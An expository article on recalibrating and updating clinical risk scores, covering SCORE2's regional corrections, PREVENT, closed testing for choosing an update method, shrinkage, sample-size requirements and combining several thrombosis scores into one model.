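The coefficients come from 45 cohorts in 13 countries, with 677,684 people and 30,121 cardiovascular events. Men and women have separate models. Both are Fine and Gray models, a type of regression for outcomes that unfold over time, which allows for the fact that someone who dies of cancer can no longer have a first heart attack. The predicted risk is

p = 1 − S^exp(linear predictor)

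where S is the probability that a person with reference values for every risk factor has no cardiovascular event in ten years. For SCORE2 the reference person is a 60-year-old non-smoker whose systolic pressure is 120 mmHg and whose total and HDL cholesterol are 6 and 1.3 mmol/L. S is 0.9605 for men and 0.9776 for women. Taking logarithms twice gives

log(−log(1 − p)) = log(−log S) + linear predictor

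On this scale the risk factors add up, as they do on the log-odds scale in a logistic model. Statisticians can therefore correct a time-to-event score with a constant and a multiplier, as in logistic recalibration.

### Four steps from statistics to a correction

The working group sorted countries into four risk regions by their yearly cardiovascular deaths per 100,000 people, standardised for age and sex: low (under 100), moderate (100 to 149), high (150 to 299) and very high (300 or more). It then made a separate correction for each sex in each region.

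The group first used the uncorrected score to predict the risk of an average person of each age. They took the average blood pressure, cholesterol and other risk factors from survey estimates for 55 countries.

Next the group estimated how often cardiovascular events occur at each age. The World Health Organization publishes cardiovascular death rates, but SCORE2 also predicts non-fatal events, so the group scaled the death rates up by a multiplier. If 2 in 1,000 men of a certain age die of cardiovascular disease each year, and registries elsewhere in the region record four first events for every such death, the estimated incidence is 8 in 1,000. The multipliers came from British, Finnish, Swedish and Estonian records and an eastern European cohort study, which together covered 10.8 million people. They fell with age and were somewhat higher for women.

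The third step regresses estimated risk on predicted risk across the age groups, with both on the log(−log(1 − risk)) scale. Suppose there were only two age groups. The score predicts 2% for the younger and 8% for the older, and the estimates from the statistics are 3% and 10%. On the transformed scale, the predictions are −3.90 and −2.48, and the estimates are −3.49 and −2.25. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.88 and a constant of −0.08.

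The last step applies the constant c and the slope d to every individual of that sex in that region:

log(−log(1 − p′)) = c + d × log(−log(1 − p))

### One man in two regions

The R package RiskScorescvd contains the coefficients and all the scaling factors in the file *R/11_SCORE2_func.R*. Its test file, *tests/testthat/test-SCORE2_func.R*, checks the code against an example from the SCORE2 supplement, a 50-year-old male smoker with a systolic pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 6.3 and HDL cholesterol of 1.4. His linear predictor is 0.322, so his uncorrected risk is 1 − 0.9605^1.38, or 5.4%.

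| | Low-risk region | Very high-risk region |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected risk | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| log(−log(1 − risk)) | −2.889 | −2.889 |
| Constant c | −0.5699 | 0.5836 |
| Slope d | 0.7476 | 0.8294 |
| Corrected value, c + d × (−2.889) | −2.730 | −1.813 |
| Corrected risk | 6.3% | 15.1% |

In the moderate-risk region his risk is 8.1%, and in the high-risk region 8.8%.

The slope d multiplies every coefficient in the score. Before correction, smoking multiplies a 60-year-old man's hazard (roughly, his rate of events) by e^0.6012, or 1.82. After correction, the factor is 1.57 in the low-risk region and 1.76 in the high-risk region. Changing the effect of smoking in this way is open to question, because d comes from comparing age groups and contains no information about smokers. If the uncorrected score rises too steeply with age, the method also weakens the effects of smoking and blood pressure,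 even if those were correct. The working group itself assumes that relative risks carry over from one population to another, and reports that they were broadly similar in the validation cohorts.

SMART2, a related score for people who already have cardiovascular disease, avoids this problem. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* multiplies the baseline hazard by one constant for each region, which leaves the relative effects of the risk factors unchanged. Like an intercept update, though, this method can't correct the spread of the predictions.

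### Ranking within and across regions

All eight values of d for people under 70 are positive (0.70 to 0.94), so recalibration doesn't change the ranking by risk of two men in the same region, or of two women. It may change the ranking of a man and a woman, because the corrections differ by sex. For example, suppose the 50-year-old smoker from the earlier example has a systolic pressure of 130, and a woman of 50 who also smokes has the same cholesterol values and a pressure of 140. In the low-risk region his risk is 5.6% and hers is 4.3%, but in the very high-risk region his is 13.3% and hers is 14.1%.

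Another break comes at age 70, when SCORE2-OP, a separate model for older people with its own coefficients and factors, replaces SCORE2. The working group expected small differences around that age. For a non-smoking man with a blood pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 and HDL of 1.3, the predicted risk in the low-risk region is 9.3% at both 69 and 70. In the very high-risk region, it rises from 22.5% at 69 to 27.9% at 70, after rising only about one percentage point the year before.

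### What the validation tested

The working group tested SCORE2 on 1,133,181 people from 25 other cohorts in 15 countries, who had 43,492 events. The C-index, the version of the AUC for time-to-event outcomes, ranged from 0.67 in a Russian cohort to 0.81 in an Italian one with only 54 events. SCORE2 ranked people slightly better than SCORE did, with a C-index 0.01 higher. Including cholesterol in the score improves the C-index by about the same amount.

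Recalibration does not change the C-index within one sex and region, so these figures test the coefficients and provide almost no evidence about the population statistics. Testing those statistics requires a calibration check. The group did this in only one validation cohort, a database of British general practice records, because it judged that the others did not reflect current levels of risk. That database had also supplied some of the multipliers, which makes the test less demanding. The good agreement with 2018 incidence rates from registries in the Netherlands, Denmark, Britain, Germany and Spain is more convincing, but all five are low- or moderate-risk countries. The high-risk and very high-risk regions, where the correction matters most, had no comparable check.

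### Weak points in the statistics

An error in the multiplier changes everyone's estimated risk almost in proportion. The working group had no suitable data for the very high-risk region, so it used the high-risk region's multipliers. If these are 20% too high, the 50-year-old smoker's risk there should be 12.7%, not 15.1%. Inaccurate death rates can distort the estimates in the same way, for instance if doctors in a country tend to record unexplained deaths as heart disease. Preventive treatment also lowers the recorded rates, so the score may understate the risk of someone who takes no medication.

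The statistics must also count the same events as the score, and definitions of cardiovascular disease vary widely. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, applied three definitions to UK Biobank, a cohort of half a million British volunteers. Under SCORE2's definition, 1.6% of women and 3.7% of men had an event within ten years. Under the definition used by QRISK3, the current British score, the figures were 4.2% and 8.5%. Using a registry with the broader definition would therefore more than double the corrected risks. Kastrati and colleagues also criticise the cohorts behind the coefficients, since 12 of the 45 did not record non-fatal events. This is a smaller worry, because the working group got similar results when it left out the cohorts with only fatal events.

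Two countries in the high-risk region can differ almost twofold in mortality and still share one correction. A national correction could also miss differences within a country. In *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts*, the old SCORE predicted nearly the same cardiovascular mortality in both cohorts, 3.2% and 3.3%, but 3.0% died in one and 1.8% in the other. No single constant for Germany could fit both, though differences in how each study followed its participants may explain part of the gap.

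Rates also go out of date. *WHO cardiovascular disease risk prediction model performance in 10 regions, China* notes that the developers of the World Health Organization's risk score have derived separate factors for 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2017. An advantage of aggregate data is that SCORE2 can be updated with new death rates and surveys, without a new ten-year study.

### Has the correction held?

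Most later studies find that SCORE2 overestimates risk. Maung, Trichia and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm*, tested it on 1,216 people in Porto and 95,660 in Mexico City. In Porto it clearly overestimated risk at the higher levels. In Mexico City, it was well calibrated despite being used outside the population it was made for, and it overestimated only slightly at the highest levels of risk. Porto had only 60 events, so the size of the error there is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and the average follow-up was 8.8 years, while the score predicts ten-year risk. In UK Biobank, Kastrati and colleagues found that SCORE2 systematically overestimated risk, most of all in older people.

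But people who join cohorts tend to be healthier than the general population, and the difference can be large. *Development of an Australian cardiovascular disease mortality risk score* recalibrated a score for cardiovascular death using national statistics, and the average man's risk came out three times as high as the cohorts alone suggested. A score calibrated to a whole population is expected to overestimate risk among volunteers. In UK Biobank, QRISK3 and the American PREVENT equations overestimated risk like SCORE2, even though their developers fitted them to individual patients' records. SCORE2's overestimation in volunteer cohorts is therefore weak evidence that the population statistics were wrong. A fairer test would need a representative sample with complete follow-up.

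Svinin, Kutsenko and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of SCORE2 on a sample from the Russian population*, came closest to validating SCORE2 for the very high-risk region. They followed 7,251 people from a Russian survey for seven years and recorded 234 events. By comparing the survey's deaths with national mortality, they estimated that about a third of events were missing from their records, and they corrected for this. After this correction, SCORE2 agreed well with the estimated risks for men (a median difference of 0.7 percentage points) but was too high for women (2.6 points). The result depends on the assumption that heart attacks and strokes were missing as often as deaths. It also depends on a Moscow study from the 1990s, which they used to estimate how much healthier survey participants are than other Russians.

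The usual treatment categories fit the region badly even when the probabilities are accurate. They put 63% of the Russian men at very high risk and only 2% at low-to-moderate risk. Svinin and colleagues propose higher cut-offs for men, which would change those shares to 20% and 18%.

Developers have meanwhile extended the method to other regions and outcomes. The ESC's *Data-driven prevention tools* lists a version for Asia and one for Latin America and the Caribbean, with results planned for the society's 2026 congress. *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease* applies it to heart failure. In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* used a modified version of the method to give an American score separate factors for each sex and ethnic group.

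### PREVENT

The American Heart Association instead fitted new equations, called PREVENT, to data from 3.3 million people in American cohorts and health records. PREVENT adds kidney function to the usual risk factors and heart failure to the outcome. It replaces the Pooled Cohort Equations, which had a reputation for overestimating risk. Because the data were recent, the new equations needed no separate correction at the start.

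In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, a study of more than 361,000 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic, the calibration slopes were close to 1 in nearly every racial and ethnic group, while those of the older equations were well below 1. These studies compare observed with predicted risk directly, so a slope below 1 means overestimation and one above 1 means underestimation. Because PREVENT predicts lower risk, fewer people would exceed an unchanged treatment threshold. According to MDCalc, a site that hosts medical calculators, the 2026 American cholesterol guideline partly compensates with lower thresholds, which nobody has yet tested prospectively.

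Other American data are less consistent. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* discusses a validation in 2.5 million veterans, where the slope was 1.09 overall but 1.29 for Black veterans. Recalibration closed only part of that gap. In 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system, recalibration helped only modestly, and adding race and social circumstances to the model changed little. The Duke study estimated observed risk with a method that ignores deaths from other causes. This inflates the observed risk, especially in groups where such deaths are common, so the method may account for some of the apparent error.

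A Chinese study, *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, recalibrated the three scores in two ways on one part of a cohort and tested them on another. For the Pooled Cohort Equations, both methods brought the average prediction within about 5% of the observed rate and gave the same C-index (0.73 for women and 0.68 for men). The first method gave calibration slopes of 0.63 and 0.66 and left predictions off by about 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points on average. The second gave slopes of 0.94 and 1.01 and left predictions off by about 0.3 to 0.4 points.

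## How many coefficients to re-estimate: tests on four clinical scores

The corrections to EuroSCORE and SCORE2 changed one or two numbers and left the relative weights of the risk factors unchanged. Such corrections are not enough if the weights have changed. Re-estimating every weight would fix this, but each extra number requires more data, and a hospital with 100 deaths may not have enough. Statisticians have tested how many numbers to re-estimate using scores for prostate cancer, brain injury, childhood infection and suicide attempts, and more recently one for lung disease.

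### A ladder of corrections

The corrections form a ladder, and each step up estimates more numbers from the new data. For a score with p coefficients:

| Step | What changes | Numbers estimated |
|---|---|---|
| No update | Nothing | 0 |
| Intercept update | The constant | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration | The constant and one common multiplier | 2 |
| Refitting | The constant and every coefficient | p + 1 |
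| Extension | The same, plus m new predictors | p + 1 + m |

A compromise between logistic recalibration and refitting is to re-estimate only those coefficients that clearly differ in the new data.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* shows the first four steps for a 2016 score updated on Chinese patients. The score predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery, and the table gives four of its eight coefficients.

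| | Original | Intercept update | Logistic recalibration | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open-chest operation | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Extended resection | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.689 | 0.898 |
| Constant | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Numbers estimated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Logistic recalibration multiplied every coefficient by 1.34, whereas refitting moved them in different directions, which can change how patients rank by risk. Suppose two patients differ only in that the first has an open-chest operation and healthy kidneys, while the second has keyhole surgery and kidney disease. The original score puts the first patient's log-odds 0.35 above the second's, and logistic recalibration widens the gap to 0.46. Refitting puts the first patient's log-odds 2.46 below the second's.

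It is unclear whether the new order is better. The AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.703, but the new value's confidence interval (0.644 to 0.762) is much wider than the gain, and that value appears to come from the same patients used to estimate the new coefficients. Opening the chest is also unlikely to protect patients from complications. The negative coefficient may have arisen because the Chinese surgeons chose open surgery for different patients, or it may be due to chance.

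### How refitting overfits

Refitting picks the coefficients that make the outcomes in the updating data most probable, so it also fits patterns that arose by chance. Masconi, Matsha and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of model updating strategies on the performance*, updated five scores for undiagnosed diabetes on 1,083 people in Cape Town, of whom 162 had the disease. They used two-thirds of the group for the updates and the rest for testing. In an extreme example, refitting the Cambridge score changed the coefficient for ex-smokers from −0.22 to −11.3, and a coefficient of −11.3 divides the odds of diabetes by about 80,000. The likely explanation is that none of the ex-smokers in the updating data had diabetes, so the refitted model gave ex-smokers almost no chance of having it.

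In the test patients, the refitted Cambridge score had an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.62 after logistic recalibration. Refitting also lowered the AUC of two of the other scores, left one unchanged and raised one slightly. The test group had only 44 people with diabetes, so each AUC is uncertain by about ±0.09 and individual comparisons are weak evidence. Still, the results don't suggest that re-estimating all the coefficients improved discrimination.

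Overfitting also lowers the calibration slope in new patients, because the regression exaggerates the effects of some predictors by chance.

### Shrinking the changes

Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping the old coefficients and refitting them to the new data. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, shrank the refitted coefficients towards their recalibrated values. They still preferred the simpler updates, and recommended refitting only with large samples and shrinkage.

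Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, describe a version that works in two steps. It starts with logistic recalibration. It then fits

logit(p′) = a + recalibrated log-odds + δ₁x₁ + … + δₚxₚ

where each δ is the change in one coefficient from its recalibrated value. The regression maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty, λ(δ₁² + … + δₚ²). If λ is 0, there is no penalty and the result is ordinary refitting. As λ grows, changes become more expensive and the coefficients move back towards logistic recalibration. The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which sets aside a tenth of the patients at a time and finds the value that best predicts the outcomes of those left out. In the lung surgery score, a penalty that halved the change for kidney disease would give a coefficient of 0.87, midway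 between 0.204 and 1.543.

Shrinkage can't make up for a lack of data, however. In the simulations in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), one model with ten predictors needs 2,460 patients for an 80% chance of acceptable calibration, or about 2,000 with shrinkage. The right amount of shrinkage is hard to estimate in small samples, which removes much of the benefit.

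### The closed testing procedure

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a way to choose a step on the ladder. It relies on the likelihood ratio test, which takes twice the difference in log-likelihood between two versions of a score. A refitted score always fits the updating data at least as well as a simpler version, because it has more numbers to adjust. If the simpler version is in fact correct, the statistic will on average equal the number of extra numbers estimated, called the degrees of freedom. Only a value well above that is evidence that the coefficients have changed. The procedure has three comparisons, usually at the 5% level:

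1. Compare the refitted score with the original, using p + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise compare the refitted score with the intercept update, using p degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt the intercept update.
3. Otherwise compare the refitted score with logistic recalibration, using p − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adopt logistic recalibration, and if it is significant, adopt the refitted score.

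The order of the tests limits false alarms. Testing three updates separately, each with a 5% error rate, would recommend a needless update more than 5% of the time. In simulations where the original score was correct, the closed procedure recommended an update in 7 to 8% of samples with five events per coefficient and in 5 to 6% of samples with 20.

Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to three scores. They estimated how the refitted scores would perform in new patients by bootstrapping, which repeats the refitting on random resamples of the patients.

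| | Prostate cancer | Brain injury | Childhood fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients (with the outcome) | 278 (136) | 822 (281) | 2,019 (223) |
| Coefficients | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Original score: intercept, slope | 2.58, 1.01 | −0.01, 1.25 | −0.18, 0.96 |
| Refitted against original | 326 on 8 df | 27 on 9 df | 36 on 13 df |
| Refitted against intercept update | 7.3 on 7 df | 27 on 8 df | 34 on 12 df |
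| Refitted against logistic recalibration | Not needed | 18 on 7 df | 33 on 11 df |
| Choice | Intercept update | Refitting | Refitting |
| Refitted score: slope in new patients | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| AUC, original and refitted | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.77 |

**Prostate cancer.** This score predicts whether a cancer is indolent, or unlikely to cause harm. Its developers used patients at two hospitals, in Texas and Hamburg, of whom 20% had indolent cancer. Among men whose cancers were found by a Rotterdam screening programme, 49% had indolent cancer. The score needed only an increase of 2.58 in its constant. This change accounts for about 319 of the total improvement of 326. Re-estimating the seven coefficients added 7.3, almost exactly what chance alone would produce.

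Refitting these coefficients would have made the score worse. The refitted score would have had a slope of 0.86 in new patients and an AUC no better than before. The coefficient for the main biopsy grade changed from −0.30 to 0.37, so a more aggressive-looking tumour would have counted as more likely to be harmless. Yet a test comparing the refitted score with only the original was highly significant, and a researcher who ran no other test would have refitted. The sample had 19 indolent cancers per coefficient, close to the 20 that Van Calster and colleagues prefer for refitting without shrinkage. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted on only the first 100 men, the slope fell to 0.76.

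**Brain injury.** The second score predicts death within six months of a head injury. Mortality was higher in the new patients than in the trials used to develop the score (34% against 24%), but the score's risk factors explained the difference, so the constant needed no correction. The slope of 1.25 means the predictions were not spread widely enough. Logistic recalibration improved the fit by about 9, and refitting improved it by another 18, compared with about 7 expected by chance. The effects of age and of two unresponsive pupils had grown by more than the common multiplier allowed.

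Even for this score, some of the change from refitting is probably noise. A common rule of thumb for shrinkage keeps the fraction (χ² − df)/χ² of each change, where χ² is the test statistic and df is its degrees of freedom. Here the fraction is (18 − 7)/18, or 0.61. The coefficient for two unresponsive pupils is 1.22 after recalibration and 1.63 after refitting, so the shrunken value is about 1.47. For prostate cancer, with changes measured from the intercept update, the fraction is 0.04, so shrinkage removes almost all of the change from refitting. Vergouwe and colleagues recommend considering shrinkage when their procedure selects refitting in a modest sample.

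**Childhood fever.** The third score estimates the chance that a feverish child in the emergency department has a serious bacterial infection. Its intercept and slope were nearly ideal, but all three tests were significant. The coefficient for a fast heartbeat had risen from −0.05 to 0.48, and that for an ill appearance had fallen from 0.32 to 0.07. Such changes can cancel out in the overall slope. Correcting them raised the AUC by only 0.01, a small practical gain despite the clear statistical result.

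Vergouwe and colleagues also report that their procedure estimates coefficients far more accurately than routine refitting. With five events per coefficient, the average squared error for the prostate score was 1.0 with their procedure and 8.0 with refitting. Shrinkage reduced these errors to 0.01 and 0.4. However, the simulations assumed that the existing score was exactly right, so any refitting could only do harm. They don't show how the procedure compares with refitting when the coefficients have changed.

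### A suicide-attempt score in five national surveys

*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) compares how well different corrections work with a fixed amount of new data. It uses five surveys of American high school students, held every two years from 2015 to 2023. Of the 68,682 students who answered the question about suicide attempts, 6,855 reported one in the past year. The score draws on 14 items such as bullying, hopelessness, alcohol use and short sleep, and leaves out direct questions about suicide. Students reported the risk factors and the attempts at the same time, so the score identifies past attempts rather than predicting future ones.

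Ma and colleagues built the score on the 2015 survey and applied it unchanged to the four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 and the slope between 0.99 and 1.01. Only the intercept drifted, from −0.27 in 2017 to −0.12 in 2019, 0.03 in 2021 and −0.15 in 2023, so the score overestimated risk in every year but 2021. Replacing it with a score built on the immediately preceding survey did not reliably help.

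They then drew samples of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey, updated the score on each sample and tested it on students from other sampling areas, repeating this 50 times. With 250 students, refitting lowered the AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. A typical sample of that size contained 19 to 27 attempts, fewer than two for each of the 14 items. The intercept update gave a higher AUC and a lower prediction error than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting still performed poorly with stronger or weaker penalties on the coefficients.

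To summarise calibration, Ma and colleagues counted how often an updated score passed a rule that they had fixed in advance. It required an intercept between −0.10 and 0.10 and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10. With the slope at 1, an intercept at the edge of this range would turn a risk of 10% into 9.1% or 10.9%, and a risk of 20% into 18.4% or 21.6%. These limits are a convention, and nobody has tested whether errors of that size matter for deciding which students need help. With 1,000 students in the updating sample, the results were:

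| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a typical updating sample | 79 | 101 | 114 | 103 |
| Intercept update | 88% | 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Logistic recalibration | 84% | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Refitting | 22% | 54% | 68% | 70% |

With 2,000 students, the intercept update passed in 92 to 100% of repetitions. In 2021 the unchanged score already passed the rule, and updating it on small samples only made its calibration more variable.

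These pass rates are probably too optimistic for a single update. Each repetition combined predictions from five updated scores, each fitted to its own sample, so their errors partly cancelled. With about 100 attempts, the standard error of the constant is roughly 0.1, so one estimate would land within 0.10 of the right value only about two-thirds of the time. Survey weights, which make some students count more than others, would lower that chance further. The comparison also favors the intercept update, because the old slope was almost perfect in every survey and only the constant needed correcting.

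### When the effects of risk factors change

An intercept update does much worse if the coefficients have changed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 2,592 combinations of sample size and differences between an older population and a new one. In one set of simulations, a risk factor had a coefficient of 0.9 in the older population and 0.5 in the new one. After an intercept update, the typical slope was 0.75 if the score came from the older patients alone and 0.81 if it came from both groups. The method was consistently wrong, since the results hardly varied between runs.

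Logistic recalibration, by contrast, gave a slope close to 1 on average, but the slope varied between runs from about 0.75 to 1.2, even when the two populations were identical. A hospital would recalibrate on only one sample, so its slope could be well above or below 1. A new score fitted to the new patients alone did worst overall. Its typical slope was 0.87 with identical populations, although the sample met the standard minimum for developing a score, and 0.73 when the patient mix, event rate and coefficients all differed.

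Elayan and colleagues recommend another method, developed by the same group. It fits one score to all the patients but gives more weight to earlier patients who resemble the new ones. It was steadier than logistic recalibration, but with all three changes at once its typical slope was only 0.81.

The group also tested a real score, which predicts death within five years of a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (2026), Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues rebuilt the score from the records of 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, then applied it to 10,907 patients diagnosed over roughly the next two years. The AUC was 0.79. The score predicted that 24% would die, and 21% did. The gap was larger in London, where it predicted 25% and 19% died,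 but in the North East of England the prediction was almost exactly right.

The value of local refitting depended on the number of patients. A score fitted only to the full set of 10,907 new patients performed about as well as the recalibrated scores. A score fitted only to the 235 patients in the North East, about 59 of whom died, had an AUC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29, compared with 0.79 and 1.01 for the original score. Updating the intercept was unnecessary there but did no visible harm.

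Developers can also correct part of the miscalibration before they release a score. Elayan and colleagues recalibrated the score on the last three years of the original data, 2010 to 2012. In patients diagnosed later, this cut the calibration intercept from 0.28 to about 0.07 without any new data. The method might not work as well elsewhere, since it depends on the recent past being more like the future than the whole development period is.

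### Where refitting improved the ranking

Van Calster and colleagues updated a score for pregnant women whose pregnancy does not show on an ultrasound scan. The pregnancy may have failed, be developing normally in the womb, or be ectopic, meaning outside the womb, which is dangerous. The score predicts the probability of each outcome from two measurements of a pregnancy hormone. Its developers had only 197 patients, 12 of them with an ectopic pregnancy. Its predictions were too extreme in new patients, with calibration slopes between 0.44 and 0.82.

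Closed testing selected refitting at both hospitals, which had 1,422 and 873 new patients. At the second hospital, the AUC for distinguishing failed from ectopic pregnancies was 0.91 with the original score, 0.93 after logistic recalibration and 0.94 after refitting. Logistic recalibration could raise the AUC here because the score has three outcomes and therefore two linear predictors. Recalibration combines the two, which can change how patients are ranked.

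Adding information helped more than re-estimating coefficients. At the first hospital, the AUC for distinguishing normal from ectopic pregnancies rose from 0.89 to 0.91 with either logistic recalibration or refitting. It reached 0.93 when Van Calster and colleagues added a second hormone, progesterone. A penalised version of the extended score kept the gain and was better calibrated.

A simpler way to extend a score is to add a variable without re-estimating each old coefficient. Masconi and colleagues added waist circumference to the Cambridge diabetes score by estimating only a constant, a multiplier for the old linear predictor and one coefficient for the new variable. In the test patients, the extended score had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the refitted score, and its predicted number of cases matched the observed number.

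### What a non-significant test can tell

The closed testing procedure keeps a simple correction unless a more complex one fits significantly better. It may keep the simple correction because that correction is adequate, or because there are too few patients to detect that a more complex one fits better. In the brain injury data, the full set of 822 patients led to refitting, while most small samples from the same set led to logistic recalibration or no update. In the fever data, the procedure kept the original score in 65% of the smallest samples. The coefficients had changed just as much in the small samples as in the full data, but the small samples provided less evidence of the change.

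Comparing every option with the refitted score makes errors even harder to detect. Suppose a score with 12 coefficients gives everyone odds that are 35% too high, an error of 0.3 in the constant, and a hospital has 100 deaths on which to test it. A test of the constant alone would detect the error about 85% of the time. The first step of the closed procedure tests the constant and all 12 coefficients together, with 13 degrees of freedom, and would detect the error less than half the time. If that step missed the error, the hospital would keep the uncorrected score. Changes in ranking are also hard to detect. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) found in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* that detecting a serious fall in the AUC, from 0.83 to 0.73, takes 81 to 106 events.

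The procedure can be defended as a test only of whether the data can support a more complex correction. A simple correction may be wrong and still predict better than a score refitted on too few patients. When Vergouwe and colleagues refitted the brain injury score on the first 200 patients, the slope in new patients was 0.82. The original predictions were not spread widely enough, and the refitted ones were too extreme by about as much. Logistic recalibration can therefore be a reasonable choice in a small sample even though the coefficients have changed. Because that choice is made for lack of data, teams that repeat such tests as records accumulate, as some do for kidney injury scores, may choose differently later.

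Large samples create the reverse problem, because a test can detect differences too small to matter to patients. Ma and colleagues therefore advise setting the acceptable error in advance, according to how people will use the score, and treating a wide confidence interval as a reason to collect more data. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) applies the same principle in a simulation, where the true risks are known, and counts a recalibration as insufficient if the average calibration error is still above 1.5 percentage points, regardless of the significance tests. A hospital can't know the true risks, but it can report the calibration intercept and slope with their intervals next to the result of the closed test. An intercept of 0.3 with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5 would then justify changing the constant even if the first step of the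 test were not significant.

### How much data each step needs

The constant needs the least data, about 100 events for a rough correction, and the slope needs more. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* gives figures for a score that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19. Estimating the observed-to-expected ratio with an interval 0.22 wide takes 182 events, and estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 408. Even with 408 events, the interval for a slope of 1 would run from 0.85 to 1.15. These figures are for testing a score, but they also apply to logistic recalibration because it estimates the same slope.

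For refitting, the old guideline is at least ten events per coefficient, or 20 without shrinkage. The prostate cancer score had a slope of 0.86 with 19 events per coefficient, which suggests that even 20 can be too few. More recent methods calculate a minimum for each score. For a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three risk factors, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives 453 people and 27 events, or nine per coefficient. This minimum is meant only to give stable performance across the whole population, and stable risk estimates for individual patients may need a larger sample.

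Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) argue in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* that an updating study should choose its sample size by how well the resulting score will perform, not by the power of a significance test. Their method simulates thousands of updated scores at a given sample size and counts how many perform well enough. Researchers might require a 90% probability that the slope falls between 0.9 and 1.1, or that the AUC is less than 0.025 below that of a score based on unlimited data. They can run the simulation with the correction they plan to use, including any shrinkage. They must also assume a true model to simulate from. For an update, the obvious candidate is the old score, but its coefficients are in doubt. Riley and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several plausible models.

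## Heart valve implantation and deep vein thrombosis: combining several models into one

A hospital with too few deaths to refit one risk score can sometimes combine several existing ones. Debray (2013), in *Meta-analysis of clinical prediction models*, counts more than 60 published models for breast cancer outcome and more than 100 for long-term recovery from brain injury. Developers usually publish a score's coefficients but not the patients' records, so anyone combining scores has a handful of formulas, each with its own predictors, and one new set of patients with known outcomes. A meta-model combines all the formulas into a single score, whereas updating only the best one would lose the evidence in the others.

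### Pooling coefficients

If the scores use the same predictors, statisticians can pool each coefficient as they would pool the results of drug trials. The pooled value is an average in which each coefficient is weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Suppose one score gives diabetes a coefficient of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1, and another gives 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. The weights are 100 and 25, so the pooled coefficient is (100 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.8)/125 = 0.48. If the coefficients differ by more than their standard errors can explain, a random-effects version adds the extra variance to each squared standard error, which makes the weights more equal. Statisticians estimate the constant from the new patients' data.

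Debray tried this for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can break off and block the lungs. The four predictors in the pooled score were cancer, recent surgery, a swollen calf and a positive D-dimer (a blood test for fragments of clot). The coefficient for recent surgery was −0.1 with a standard error of 0.4 when estimated from the new patients alone. Pooling moved it to between 0.4 and 0.5 and cut the standard error to about 0.1. The AUC in other patients rose from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74, a gain no larger than its uncertainty.

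Pooling is hard to justify when the scores use different predictors, because a coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the score. For example, age has a larger coefficient in a score that leaves out kidney function, since older people tend to have worse kidneys. The other methods combine the scores' predictions, which avoids this problem.

### Model averaging and its collapsing weights

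In *Meta-analysis and aggregation of multiple published prediction models*, Debray, Koffijberg and colleagues (2014) combined five thrombosis scores that use different predictors. The new data came from 1,028 patients in Dutch general practice, 131 of whom had a clot. The Wells, modified Wells and Hamilton scores add up points and were developed with data from hospital patients. The Gagne and Oudega scores are logistic regression models from general practice.

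Model averaging takes four steps:

1. Update each score on the new patients.
2. Calculate every patient's risk under each updated score.
3. Give each score a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and average the risks.
4. Regress the log-odds of the averaged risks on the predictors, which produces one formula.

The weights come from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises re-estimated numbers:

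BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + u × ln(N)

weight = e^(−BIC/2) / (sum of e^(−BIC/2) over all the scores)

Here u is the number of values re-estimated for that score, and N is the number of new patients. The points scores needed new coefficients, so their penalties were large. The last column gives the weights from stacked regression, an alternative to averaging.

| Score | Original AUC | Numbers re-estimated | Log-likelihood | BIC | Averaging weight | Stacking weight |
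|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
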